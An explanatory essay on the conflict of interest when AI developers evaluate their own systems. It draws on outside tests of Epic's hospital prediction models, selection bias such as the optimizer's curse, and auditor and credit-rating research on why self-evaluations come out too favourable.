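# Conflicts of interest when the developer of an AI system also judges its safety

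## What it means for a developer to judge its own AI system

The developer of an AI system usually also tests it, publishes the results and decides whether it is good enough to use, and it gains if the answer is yes. Epic Systems, an American company that supplies hospitals with electronic health records, also supplies the End of Life Care Index, a model that estimates an adult's risk of dying within a year. Epic's fact sheet for customers gives the index an accuracy score of 0.86 for cancer patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. *Comparison of 1-year mortality predictions from vendor-supplied versus academic model* (Gensheimer, Lu and Ramchandran, 2025) reports that the index scored 0.73 when tested on 1,283 patients with metastatic cancer at Stanford's clinics.

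The study doesn't show that Epic inflated its figure. Epic's 0.86 covers cancer patients in general, while the Stanford test included only patients whose cancer had spread, who are harder to rank by risk because nearly all of them face a high risk of death. Epic had also warned in the fact sheet that the index might work less well for cancer patients than for others, because hospital records don't reliably record a cancer's stage in a form the model can use. The hospital also had a stake in the result, because Gensheimer and colleagues had built a rival model at Stanford, which they put through the same test and scored at 0.82. To judge either model, a reader therefore needs to know who produced each number, which patients they used, and what they stood to gain.

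### Conflict of interest

The term "conflict of interest" is less accusatory in its technical sense than in everyday speech. *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report on American medicine, defines it as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgment about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve. For a doctor that is the patient's welfare, and for someone testing an AI system it is an accurate account of how well the system works. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or colleagues, and most of them are legitimate. Institutions write their rules around money mainly because it is easier to count, not because it corrupts people more than ambition does.

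Much medical AI comes from university hospitals, where the researchers may have nothing to sell. But a researcher who has spent years on a model and built a reputation on it still has a reason to hope it works.

On this definition, the conflict exists whether or not it changes any result. The National Academies describe finding one as "a judgment about the situation and not about the professional". Professionals often reply that critics should look at their real motives or the quality of their work, but both are hard to judge. Outsiders can rarely establish motives, and a person can be swayed without noticing. The people who depend on the work often can't judge its quality, or can do so only after the damage is done. Many research decisions are also close calls. A tester has to decide, for example, what to do with patients who lose contact before the year is up, or what score should trigger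 an alarm. An honest developer could make a couple of dozen such choices, each defensible, and still arrive at a figure that is too high.

The same reasoning applies to companies. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) see a "structural conflict of interest" at the firms that build the most capable general-purpose models, because those firms compete on speed and market position while deciding when their own systems are too risky to release. Several of the paper's authors also have a conflict of interest, in the same non-accusing sense, because they work for organisations that assess AI systems and could gain business from the audits it recommends.

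### First, second and third parties

Auditors classify evaluations by the tester's relationship to the developer. In a first-party evaluation, the developer evaluates its own system. In a second-party evaluation, the developer hires a contractor, such as a consulting firm, to do it. In a third-party evaluation, the evaluator has no commercial or contractual tie to the developer. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on AI audits in the European Union, makes the same distinctions.

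Not everyone uses these terms the same way. If a company pays a consultant to examine its model, the evaluation is second-party in the terms just given. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard that defines the vocabulary of testing and certification, the consultant's work is first-party if the company controls it, and "second-party" refers to buyers, users and the bodies that represent them. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a study of what AI auditing can learn from other industries, uses "third-party" for some audits that the audited company commissions, such as a human rights assessment of Facebook's entry into Myanmar, for which Facebook engaged the assessor. The same consultant could therefore carry any of the three labels. Raji and colleagues acknowledge that the terms are unsettled and advise readers to look at the actual arrangement.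 That seems right, and it is worth finding out who paid for any evaluation that a company calls "third-party".

For most purposes, a hospital that tests a model it has bought is much closer to a third party than to a contractor. It has a contract with the developer, but as a customer. The developer doesn't hire or pay the hospital, and the hospital suffers if the model is bad. However, managers who have already committed to a system may not welcome bad news about it.

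Having no tie to the developer is also different from having no stake in the result. ISO/IEC distinguishes independence, which is freedom from another organisation's control, from impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome. The Stanford researchers were independent of Epic, but they had a competing model to show. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, ran into a similar problem when they classified 248 sources of test results that appeared after AI models' release. In 20 of these sources, a developer had published results for its own model alongside results for other developers' models. Reuel and colleagues counted the results for its own model as first-party and the rest as third-party. That is a consistent rule, but a company measuring its competitors is hardly a disinterested judge. (Some of the study's own co-authors had worked on models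 or evaluations that it covers, which they disclosed.)

### New data and new judges

Medical researchers call a test internal validation when the data come from the same source as the model's training data. Typically, the developers set aside a random share of their patients before training and test the model on those. External validation uses data from other places or times. The term describes only the data, so the developer may still run the test. Independent validation means testing by people who did not build the model and do not gain from its success. Either kind of data can be used by either the developer or an independent tester, which gives four combinations.

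| | Data from the same source as the training data | Data from other places or times |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer tests** | Internal validation: Stanford's researchers score their model on the 20% of patients they held back from training | External validation by the developer: Stanford's researchers score their model, trained in 2020, on patients seen in 2021 and 2022 |
| **Outsiders test** | Independent check on old data: an outside statistician recalculates the results for the held-back patients | Independent external validation: Stanford's researchers score Epic's index on Stanford's patients |

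*Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* shows that developers can test their models on new data and still be judging their own work. The researchers built models to predict which patients would miss appointments at a joint-replacement clinic. Besides testing on random splits, they trained models on 13,122 appointments from before 2024 and tested them on 4,492 from January 2024 onwards. Patients missed fewer of the later appointments (5.1%, against 7.5% earlier), so this tested whether the models would hold up as conditions changed. But the same researchers had chosen the cut-off date, the outcome and the measures of success.

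A new judge can find errors without studying any new patients. Gensheimer and colleagues report that their Stanford model flagged 484 patients as high-risk and that 65% of those patients died within a year. That would be about 315 deaths, yet only 297 of all 1,283 patients died. The other figures they give for the same cut-off imply that the share was nearer 46%, which is still higher than the 38% for Epic's index. This looks like a simple slip, but it makes their own model look better than it was. To their credit, they posted the anonymised predictions and outcomes, so anyone can redo the analysis.

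When the data and the judge change together, it is hard to tell which one changed the result. The drop from 0.86 to 0.73 could come from Stanford's patients, from choices Epic made in its own test, or from both, and we can't tell from two numbers how much each contributed. Outsiders also don't pick models to test at random. The Stanford researchers tested the index partly because some of its predictions had looked wrong to them in their own clinics. If hospitals tend to test the models they already distrust, published outside tests will make vendors' models look somewhat worse than they are on average.

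### Six decisions inside an evaluation

Independence comes in degrees, because an evaluation involves several decisions and a developer can hand over one while keeping the rest. Six of them matter most:

1. which outcome counts
2. which data the test uses
3. who runs the test
4. who chooses and pays the tester
5. who may publish the results
6. who decides on release

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) states that frontier AI companies largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, what the public sees and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and colleagues work for evaluation organisations, so they have an interest in the matter, but their description fits what Brundage and colleagues report about developers' influence over the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

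The definition of the outcome and the choice of measure can determine whether a model looks good or bad. In *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show*, Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) tested another Epic model, which predicts missed appointments, on 92,457 patients of a public health system in Texas. In their main analysis, a cancelled appointment did not count as a no-show, and the model was modestly useful for deciding whom to remind. When they instead used the outcome definition that Epic uses for the model's second version, the same model ranked patients better, but its predicted risks matched the outcomes less closely and its practical benefit disappeared.

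The choice of data matters about as much, because whoever picks the patients has a good deal of influence over the score. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) collected outside tests of Epic's models. In one study of more than 215,000 people aged 65 or over, the End of Life Care Index scored 0.82, well above its 0.73 among Stanford's cancer patients. Neither figure is wrong, because each describes a different group of patients.

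A developer can undo the benefit of an outside tester by controlling payment and publication. Raji and colleagues cite the audit that HireVue, a hiring-software company, commissioned from the consultancy ORCAA. HireVue acted as the intermediary between the auditors and the public, and there were conflicting accounts of the audit's findings. The decision to release a product is also separate from the testing, since a developer can let outsiders run an excellent test and publish the results, then launch the product regardless.

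One argument for leaving some of these decisions with developers is that they know their systems better than anyone else, including where those systems are likely to break. Brundage and colleagues note that a company's statements about its own systems draw on inside access but lack credibility, while outsiders are credible but often lack that access. An outsider who chooses the wrong outcome to measure, or who never learns about a known weakness, could produce a test that is independent but uninformative. Whether all six decisions are worth moving to outsiders, or only some, is therefore an empirical question.

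### How to read the accuracy figures

The scores of 0.86 and 0.73 are AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who had the event (a case) than to a randomly chosen person who didn't (a non-case).

In a group of five patients, for example, the model gave scores of 80 and 40 to the two who died, and 60, 30 and 10 to the three who survived. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor makes six pairs. The patient with 80 outranks all three survivors, and the patient with 40 outranks all but the one with 60. The model ranked five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The gap in the opening example is larger than it looks, because an AUROC of 0.86 means 14 wrongly ranked pairs in every hundred, and 0.73 means 27, almost twice as many.

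The AUROC measures only how well the model ranks patients. To act on a score, a hospital has to choose a threshold for alerts, and other measures describe how those alerts perform. Epic's index counts a score of 45 or more as high-risk, and it flagged 484 patients at Stanford.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. The index flagged 186 of the 297 patients who died, or 63%.
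- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the model leaves unflagged. Here that was 688 of 986 survivors, or 70%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct: 186 of 484, or 38%.
- Calibration is the match between predicted and actual risk. Of 100 patients whom a model gives a 20% risk, about 20 should have the event.

An index can do better on one of these measures and worse on another. Epic had reported a positive predictive value of 25% for the high-risk group, and the index exceeded that at Stanford even though its AUROC was much lower. This happened because 23% of the Stanford patients died within a year, compared with about 1.5% of the people on whom Epic developed the index, and an alert is more likely to be correct where deaths are common. If the index kept its Stanford sensitivity and specificity in a population where 1.5% die, about 3 alerts in 100 would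 be correct. In practice, sensitivity and specificity also vary between populations. In the study of older adults that Patel and colleagues include, sensitivity was 23% and specificity 98% at the same threshold of 45.

A model's average predicted risk can be accurate even when the model is poorly calibrated. In the Texas test of the no-show model, the average predicted risk almost exactly matched the actual no-show rate of 23%, but the model overstated the risk for high-risk patients and understated it for low-risk ones. An AUROC cannot detect this kind of error because it depends only on how the model ranks patients, and halving every predicted risk would leave that ranking unchanged.

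## How a developer's own evaluation comes out too favourable

A developer's published score can exceed its system's true performance for several reasons, and only some of them require anyone to want a good result. "True performance" here means performance in the use the developer intends, and the excess over it is the optimistic bias. One way to write that bias is as a sum:

reported − true performance = overfitting + difference in patients + choice of outcome + selection among analyses + non-publication

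- Overfitting: a model learns accidents of its training data along with real patterns, so it scores better on those patients than on new ones from the same hospital.
- Difference in patients (or users): the people in the test are easier to rank than the people the system will serve.
- Choice of outcome: the developer scores the model on something easier to predict than what its users care about.
- Selection among analyses: the developer tries several models or analyses and reports one that did well partly by luck.
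- Non-publication: weak results stay in a drawer, so the scores a reader can find are better than the average score.

The sum is only a way to keep track of the terms, which overlap. Two of them can also be negative. For example, a developer that happens to test on patients with unusually difficult cases will understate how good its model is.

Outsiders also have difficulty telling overfitting from selective publication. *Prediction models for prolonged air leak after pulmonary surgery*, a review of models that predict a complication of lung surgery, found four with AUROCs above 0.90. All four came from single hospitals, with between 82 and 539 patients. Two models from studies of 30,926 and 6,236 patients scored 0.71 and 0.68. The reviewers suspect overfitting, which is worst in small samples. But scores also vary more by chance in small studies, so publishing only the high ones would produce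 the same pattern. *Early warning of postoperative recurrence in trigeminal neuralgia*, a review of models for a facial pain disorder, found a similarly ambiguous pattern. Published scores should scatter evenly around their average of 0.86, but the low ones were largely missing. This suggests that researchers left weak models unpublished, though overfitting in small studies could also explain it.

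Overfitting and differences in patients can make results too favourable without any motive. A university hospital tests on its own patients because those are the patients it has. The choice of outcome may depend on what the records contain. Selection requires only that the developer prefers higher scores, which is a normal part of building models. Non-publication requires someone who prefers good results, but that person may be a journal editor rather than the developer.

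A developer with a motive can make its own evaluation look more favourable. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, list a dozen ways to do this. Researchers can change the outcome, remove patients whom the model fits badly, re-split the data until one split gives a good score, or round 0.79 up to 0.8. White and colleagues add that some researchers who do this believe they are following standard practice.

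Researchers looked for signs of bias in 306,888 AUROC values from medical abstracts. Too many values fall just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the cut-offs that textbooks label "acceptable" or "excellent", and too few fall just below. Nothing about disease makes 0.81 much more likely than 0.79, so the pattern must come from people's choices. It also appears in *PLOS ONE*, a journal that doesn't select papers for novelty, so editors are probably not the whole explanation. However, the pattern gives little indication of how large the bias is, because moving a score from 0.79 to 0.81 adds only 0.02. The abstracts also cover tests by outsiders, not just by developers.

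### Reporting the best of ten

Selecting among honest measurements can produce a sizeable bias. Suppose a developer builds ten variants of a model, each with a true AUROC of 0.80, and tests them on patients it held back from training. Each measurement has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of 0.02, roughly what a test on 1,000 patients gives if 200 of them have the event. Each score is as likely to be above 0.80 as below it.

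The developer then reports the best one. For that score to fall below 0.80, all ten would have to, and if their errors are independent the chance of this is 1 in 1,024. To find the average excess, start with the chance that all ten errors are smaller than some value x, which is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance for one error. The expected value of the largest error, in standard errors, is then

∫ x · 10 · Φ(x)⁹ · φ(x) dx ≈ 1.54

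where φ is the bell curve. (*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists such values for many sample sizes.) Reporting the best of ten therefore adds 1.54 × 0.02, or about 0.03, and a model with a true AUROC of 0.80 goes on record at 0.83.

| Equally good variants tested | Excess in standard errors | Excess in AUROC if the standard error is 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.011 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.017 |
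| 10 | 1.54 | 0.031 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.050 |

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It holds even when the variants are not equally good, and *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The winner's measured score is at least as high as that of the truly best variant, and its true score is no higher. The measured score minus the true score is therefore at least as large for the winner as for the best variant. Since this difference averages zero for the best variant, it averages at least zero for the winner.

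The excess is often smaller than in the table. Developers usually test all their variants on the same patients, so a lucky draw of patients raises every score together. If the errors have a correlation of 0.75, the excess for ten variants halves, to about 0.015. Real differences between the variants also reduce the excess, because the best one then tends to win on merit. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports that with three options spaced one standard error apart, the winner's score is too high by 0.54 standard errors. With a spacing of three standard errors, the excess is only 0.07. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error, which an outside consultant pointed out.

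A developer can remove this bias without outside help by testing the winning model again on new patients and reporting only the second score. *Over-optimism in unsupervised microbiome analysis* applies this procedure to data on gut bacteria, picking the best of many methods on one random subset and then checking it on another. The paper notes that trying several methods can inflate results even when researchers have "the best intentions". Retesting by one developer doesn't correct for non-publication, which can inflate published scores in the same way. If ten teams each test a single model and only the team with the best score publishes, the published score is too high by the same 0.03, even though no team picked among its own results.

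### Why trying to be impartial isn't enough

In *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 1997), Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein argued that financial auditors, whom the audited company hires and pays, mostly go wrong while they are forming a judgment, before they report anything. The auditors don't notice it happening. People often think of a conflict of interest as a temptation to report something other than the answer the professional knows is right. Codes of ethics and the threat of fines should do a lot to prevent such deliberate misreporting, but less to prevent errors that auditors don't notice they are making.

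The main evidence comes from experiments by Loewenstein and other researchers on a lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Participants played either the plaintiff or the defendant, read the same case file, and predicted how much a judge had awarded. Plaintiffs predicted substantially more than defendants did, although the predictions stayed secret and couldn't affect the award. The researchers tried to eliminate this gap by paying participants for accurate predictions and by having them write an essay arguing the other side's case, but neither had a measurable effect. Participants who were told about the bias were convinced that it would affect their opponents.

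When participants learned their role only after reading the file, the bias shrank substantially, and almost all the pairs settled quickly. This suggests that the bias forms as people take in the evidence. Developers can't easily copy this fix, because they know from the start which model is theirs.

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors from a large accounting firm five hypothetical cases that the accounting rules left unclear. The auditors approved the company's accounts 29% of the time when told that the company had hired them, and 21% of the time when told that an outside investor had. In a second experiment, 56 members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a company. Each then privately estimated the company's value, with a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's valuation, which was $14 million.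 The sellers' advisers averaged $17.6 million and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. Both groups thought that their role had shifted their estimates by less than $1 million on average.

Some of these advisers showed the same bias even though they received a flat fee and gained nothing by favouring either side. This is a reason for caution about second-party evaluation, because a contractor whose pay doesn't depend on the result may still come to see the system as the client does.

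The 1997 conclusion that auditor independence is impossible is too strong. *An experimental investigation of self-serving biases in an auditing trust game* calls it extreme, and even the auditors supposedly hired by the company rejected its accounts 71% of the time. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that environmental auditors in Gujarat, India, reported more honestly under new rules on who chose, paid and checked them. The laboratory results show a modest average bias in unclear cases, which nobody could prove from any single decision.

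Software developers may bias an evaluation simply by choosing when to look for bugs. Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021), in *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, point out that researchers will probably check their code if their own new method does badly, but accept a bad result for a competing method. For one family of tools for cleaning up genetic data, they found that the newer method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons run by the newer method's designers. In later comparisons by people who had designed neither method, the newer one won 64% of the time. Newer methods seem to be better on average, but by less than their designers' papers imply.

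### Repeat business, shopping and silence

Markets might be expected to punish a judge whose verdicts are too kind. Credit rating agencies, which grade bonds by their risk of default, are a well-studied case in which this often failed, and there the companies that issue the bonds pay for the ratings. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model an agency that privately gets an imperfect signal of whether an investment is good. A favourable rating earns it a fee, but if the investment then defaults, its reputation suffers. In simplified form, the agency inflates a rating when

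extra fee from a favourable rating > chance of default × cost to its reputation

An agency might earn an extra $1 million fee by inflating a rating, but lose a reputation worth $20 million if the investment defaults. If the chance of default is 10%, the expected loss is $2 million and the agency does better by rating honestly. If it is 3%, the expected loss is $0.6 million and the agency does better by inflating. The model therefore predicts more inflation in boom times, when fewer investments fail. Repeat business increases the gain from inflating, since an agency that offends a regular client loses future fees as well. The model also needs some investors who take ratings at face value, because an inflated rating is worth little if every buyer knows it is inflated.

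The issuer in this model sees a proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for it, and can go to another agency instead. Bolton and colleagues find that a market with two agencies can work less well than one with a single agency, because the issuer gets two chances at a good rating. Camanho, Deb and Liu (2010), in *Credit Rating and Competition*, also find that competition makes agencies more prone to inflate ratings. Sangiorgi and Spatt (2015), in *Opacity, Credit Rating Shopping and Bias*, describe a real case in which Moody's share of the ratings on commercial mortgage deals reportedly fell from 75% to 25% after it raised its standards.

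Shopping for ratings inflates the published ratings even when every agency is honest, because the higher of two unbiased ratings tends to be too high. If the two errors are independent, picking the higher rating adds 0.56 standard errors on average. A developer that tests its own model can produce the same bias without a second agency by choosing the most favourable of its own analyses.

According to a well-known argument, a developer's freedom to withhold results should not matter, because buyers will draw their own conclusions from silence. Suppose four sellers have models with AUROCs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and each can publish a truthful test result. If nobody publishes, buyers assume the average, 0.75, so the sellers with 0.9 and 0.8 gain by publishing. Buyers then assume that the two silent models average 0.65, so the seller with 0.7 publishes as well. The last silent seller must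 have the worst model, so buyers know how all four models perform without any law requiring disclosure.

The argument depends on buyers knowing that a test result exists. If there are also four sellers who have never tested their models, which would also average 0.75, a silent seller may have nothing to publish. If only the sellers with 0.9 and 0.8 publish, the six silent models average about 0.72, so the seller with 0.7 does better by keeping quiet. The published scores then average 0.85, although the four tested models average 0.75.

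Sangiorgi and Spatt show that published credit ratings can be too favourable even when agencies are honest and investors are fully rational, provided that investors can't see how many ratings an issuer obtained. Investors allow for the missing ratings on average, but they can't tell which issuers are hiding one, so they finance some bad projects. In their model, the bias disappears if every contact between issuer and agency is public. AI developers mostly choose which internal tests to mention, and some have privately tested several variants of a model before entering one on a public leaderboard.

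### The case for self-evaluation

Developers' own tests are still valuable, and for some purposes they are irreplaceable. Developers know their systems best and can use material that privacy law or trade secrecy keeps from outsiders. They can test a system every day while there is time to fix it, whereas an outside evaluator often sees only the finished product. They may also lose customers and face lawsuits if the system fails.

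Developers' greater expertise makes it harder to compare their evaluations with those of outsiders. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) took two pairs of methods for analysing genetic data and tested each method using the data, competitors and measures of success chosen by the designers of the other method in the pair. Three of the four methods did worse than in their original papers, mainly because of the different data, though four methods are too few to generalise from. Designers may get better results because they favour their own methods, but also because they work on the kind of problem their method suits and know how to run it properly. Nießl and colleagues also found a mistake in one of the original papers that had favoured the competing methods, and correcting it made the designers' own method look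 better.

A developer's slightly biased estimate can also be closer to the truth than an outsider's unbiased estimate from little data. In the best-of-ten example, the reported score typically misses the true one by about 0.033. An outsider who tests a single variant on 250 patients instead of 1,000 has no bias but a standard error of 0.04, which is larger. The outsider needs a little over a third as many patients as the developer to do better. However, the developer's errors are nearly all overestimates, so they don't cancel out when a hospital looks at many vendors' products, and they make buying a product look better than going without one.

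A developer may look harder for faults if it can do so in private. Sangiorgi and Spatt mention earlier theoretical work in which requiring sellers to publish every result leads some of them not to test at all. Incentives also differ within a company. Duflo and colleagues cite research on a credit rating agency whose internal surveillance team judged complex securities more accurately than the team that dealt with clients.

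Reputation keeps a developer honest, as it does a rating agency, only if the gain from overstating is smaller than the chance of exposure times the harm exposure would do to the developer. That is plausible for a spam filter, because users notice lost mail within days and can switch to a competitor. It is much less plausible for a model that predicts death within a year. Doctors see outcomes one patient at a time, so a hospital could rely on the model for years without noticing that it ranks patients much less well than the vendor's figure suggests. If the feared failure is rare and severe, a developer can overstate its system's safety for a long time before anything contradicts it, much as rating agencies could during a boom.

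Legal liability makes being caught more damaging for a developer, but it directly deters only deliberate exaggeration. If Moore and colleagues are right that most bias is unconscious, heavier penalties will help mainly when they lead a developer to change its procedures, for example by choosing the outcome measure and the analysis before anyone sees a result and by keeping untouched data for the final test. Self-evaluation is most trustworthy where the developer takes both of these steps, buyers can find out which tests it ran, and failures are discovered quickly.

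## Epic's hospital prediction models: the vendor's figures and the hospitals' tests

Hospitals have tested two versions of Epic's sepsis model. The first did much worse than Epic had reported, while the second did about as well as reported. Epic tested both versions itself and stood to gain from both, so comparing them helps separate the effect of its interests from that of its methods.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague, so hospitals would like a warning before doctors suspect sepsis.

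Epic built version 1 of the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three unnamed health systems and released it in 2018. The model is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted facts from the patient's record. It scores every patient from 0 to 100 several times an hour. Epic suggested that hospitals set the alert threshold between 5 and 8, and it reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted the model.

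### Version 1 at Michigan

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUROC of 0.63. With the alert threshold set at 6, the stays divided as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
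| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Wong, Otles and colleagues report the totals, the number of alerts and the 1,709 missed cases, and the other figures follow by subtraction. Sensitivity was 843 out of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity was 29,775 out of 35,903, or 83%. About 7% of the stays (more exactly 6.6%) involved sepsis, so the share of alerts that were correct was

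(0.066 × 0.33) / (0.066 × 0.33 + 0.934 × 0.17) ≈ 0.12

Staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. About 7% of patients picked at random would have had sepsis, so flagged patients were slightly less than twice as likely to have it.

Of the 843 patients the model identified, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics. That is 38 alerts for every patient whose treatment an alert might have sped up.

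Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed these findings in a statement. Epic argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team willing to check many patients but would not suit ward doctors and nurses. It said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it, and pointed out that the model would probably have found those 183 patients, whom the hospital might otherwise have missed.

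The point about the threshold is fair for false alarms, but it can't explain the low AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold. A threshold of 6 was also within Epic's suggested range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms, but the model would probably also have missed some of the 183 patients. The point about tuning is stronger, and Epic later acted on it.

Epic added that its customers had "complete transparency" into the model. Customers could read Epic's documentation, but patients and most outside researchers could not, because Epic keeps it on a website that requires an institutional login.

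Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic wasn't wrong in its analysis and that the two sides had defined the onset and timing of sepsis differently. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), he also asked people on Twitter not to "dunk" on Epic. But he thought the company deserved more scrutiny than other developers because it sells its own models and also controls the platform on which competing models have to run.

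### What the two sides measured

To train or test the model, Epic first had to decide which past patients had had sepsis. It used billing codes, which hospitals enter to get paid and which vary between hospitals and departments. Epic also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the cases that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised them. Hospitals mainly want help with the cases that clinicians miss or recognise late.

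Epic also included antibiotic orders among the model's inputs. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the model's score jumps at 12:15 because of the order, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 2 p.m. The model gets credit for nearly two hours' warning in a test that counts every score before 2 p.m., even though the doctor already suspected sepsis. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer has leaked into the model's inputs.

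*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured how much this matters, using 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 3,766 of them with sepsis. It scored version 1 three times, each time counting fewer of the model's predictions. Signs of treatment included orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures and lactate, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

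| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The same model, tested on the same patients, produced results ranging from very good to no better than guessing. Epic's range of 0.76 to 0.83 falls between these extremes. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria, so the last two rows differ for most of those patients.

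Leakage probably doesn't account for the whole drop from 0.62 to 0.47. Epic's model also has less data early in a stay. The median number of clinical orders was 22 at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when the patient met the criteria. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, but no clinicians' orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09, compared with 0.15 for Epic's model, suggests that more than half of the drop in Epic's model would have happened without leakage.

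The scoring method may also have pushed the last figure down. Kamran and colleagues gave each stay the highest score the model produced during the period they counted. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within about five hours, so the model had produced only a dozen or so scores for them, while half of the other patients stayed for more than three and a half days. During a long stay, the model has hundreds of chances to produce a high score for a patient without sepsis. That would help explain how a model with some predictive value could score below 0.5.

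Outside tests don't always give lower figures than Epic's. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) notes that a 2023 study by Cull and colleagues, a separate hospital team, found an AUROC of 0.83 for version 1, using diagnosis codes to define sepsis. That is the top of Epic's range. The study covered one hospital, whose patients may have been easier to rank by risk than Michigan's, but the result is what one would expect if most of the disagreement was about the definition of sepsis.

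Cull and colleagues also reported that the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after their hospital introduced alerts based on the model. Dutta and colleagues treat this result with caution, because hospitals that look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. Epic also promoted an independent study from MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, that had found sepsis alerts useful. A company representative discussed the study in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*. A model with a mediocre AUROC can still help patients if it prompts staff to act sooner, but that wouldn't make the advertised AUROC correct.

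### The same model in nine hospitals

The model might have performed unusually badly in Michigan, so Lyons and colleagues tested version 1 at nine hospitals in one network. Patel and colleagues obtained each hospital's results from the Lyons team. The AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at every hospital.

The two worst results, 0.54 and 0.56, came from the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of stays. The two best, both 0.72, came from hospitals where it occurred in 4% to 5% of stays. The pattern isn't perfect, since one hospital with a rate of 8% scored 0.70. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the model also did worse where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. Very sick patients often have abnormal vital signs and blood tests whether or not they have sepsis,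 so it is hard to tell which of them have it.

The best and worst hospitals differ by 0.18, about as much as Epic's figures differ from Michigan's. A hospital that relied on the average of the nine could therefore be misled almost as badly as one that relied on Epic's figures.

### Epic's other models

The meta-analysis by Patel and colleagues combined 22 outside studies of Epic's models, covering more than 2.3 million patients. Besides sepsis, the models predict deterioration (an emergency transfer to intensive care, or death on the ward), readmission within 30 days, death within a year, and missed appointments. Patel and colleagues found only one outside study of the intensive-care model in the last row, so there is no average for it.

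| Model | Epic's AUROC | Outside average | Lowest and highest outside result | Outside studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 | 7 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 | 3 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 | 5 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 | 3 |
| No-show | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 | 2 |
| Death in intensive care | 0.90 | – | 0.89 | 1 |

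All six outside figures are below Epic's. If Epic's figures were as likely to be too low as too high, the chance of this would be 1 in 64. However, two of the gaps are only 0.01, and the interpretation of some others depends on which patients the outside studies included.

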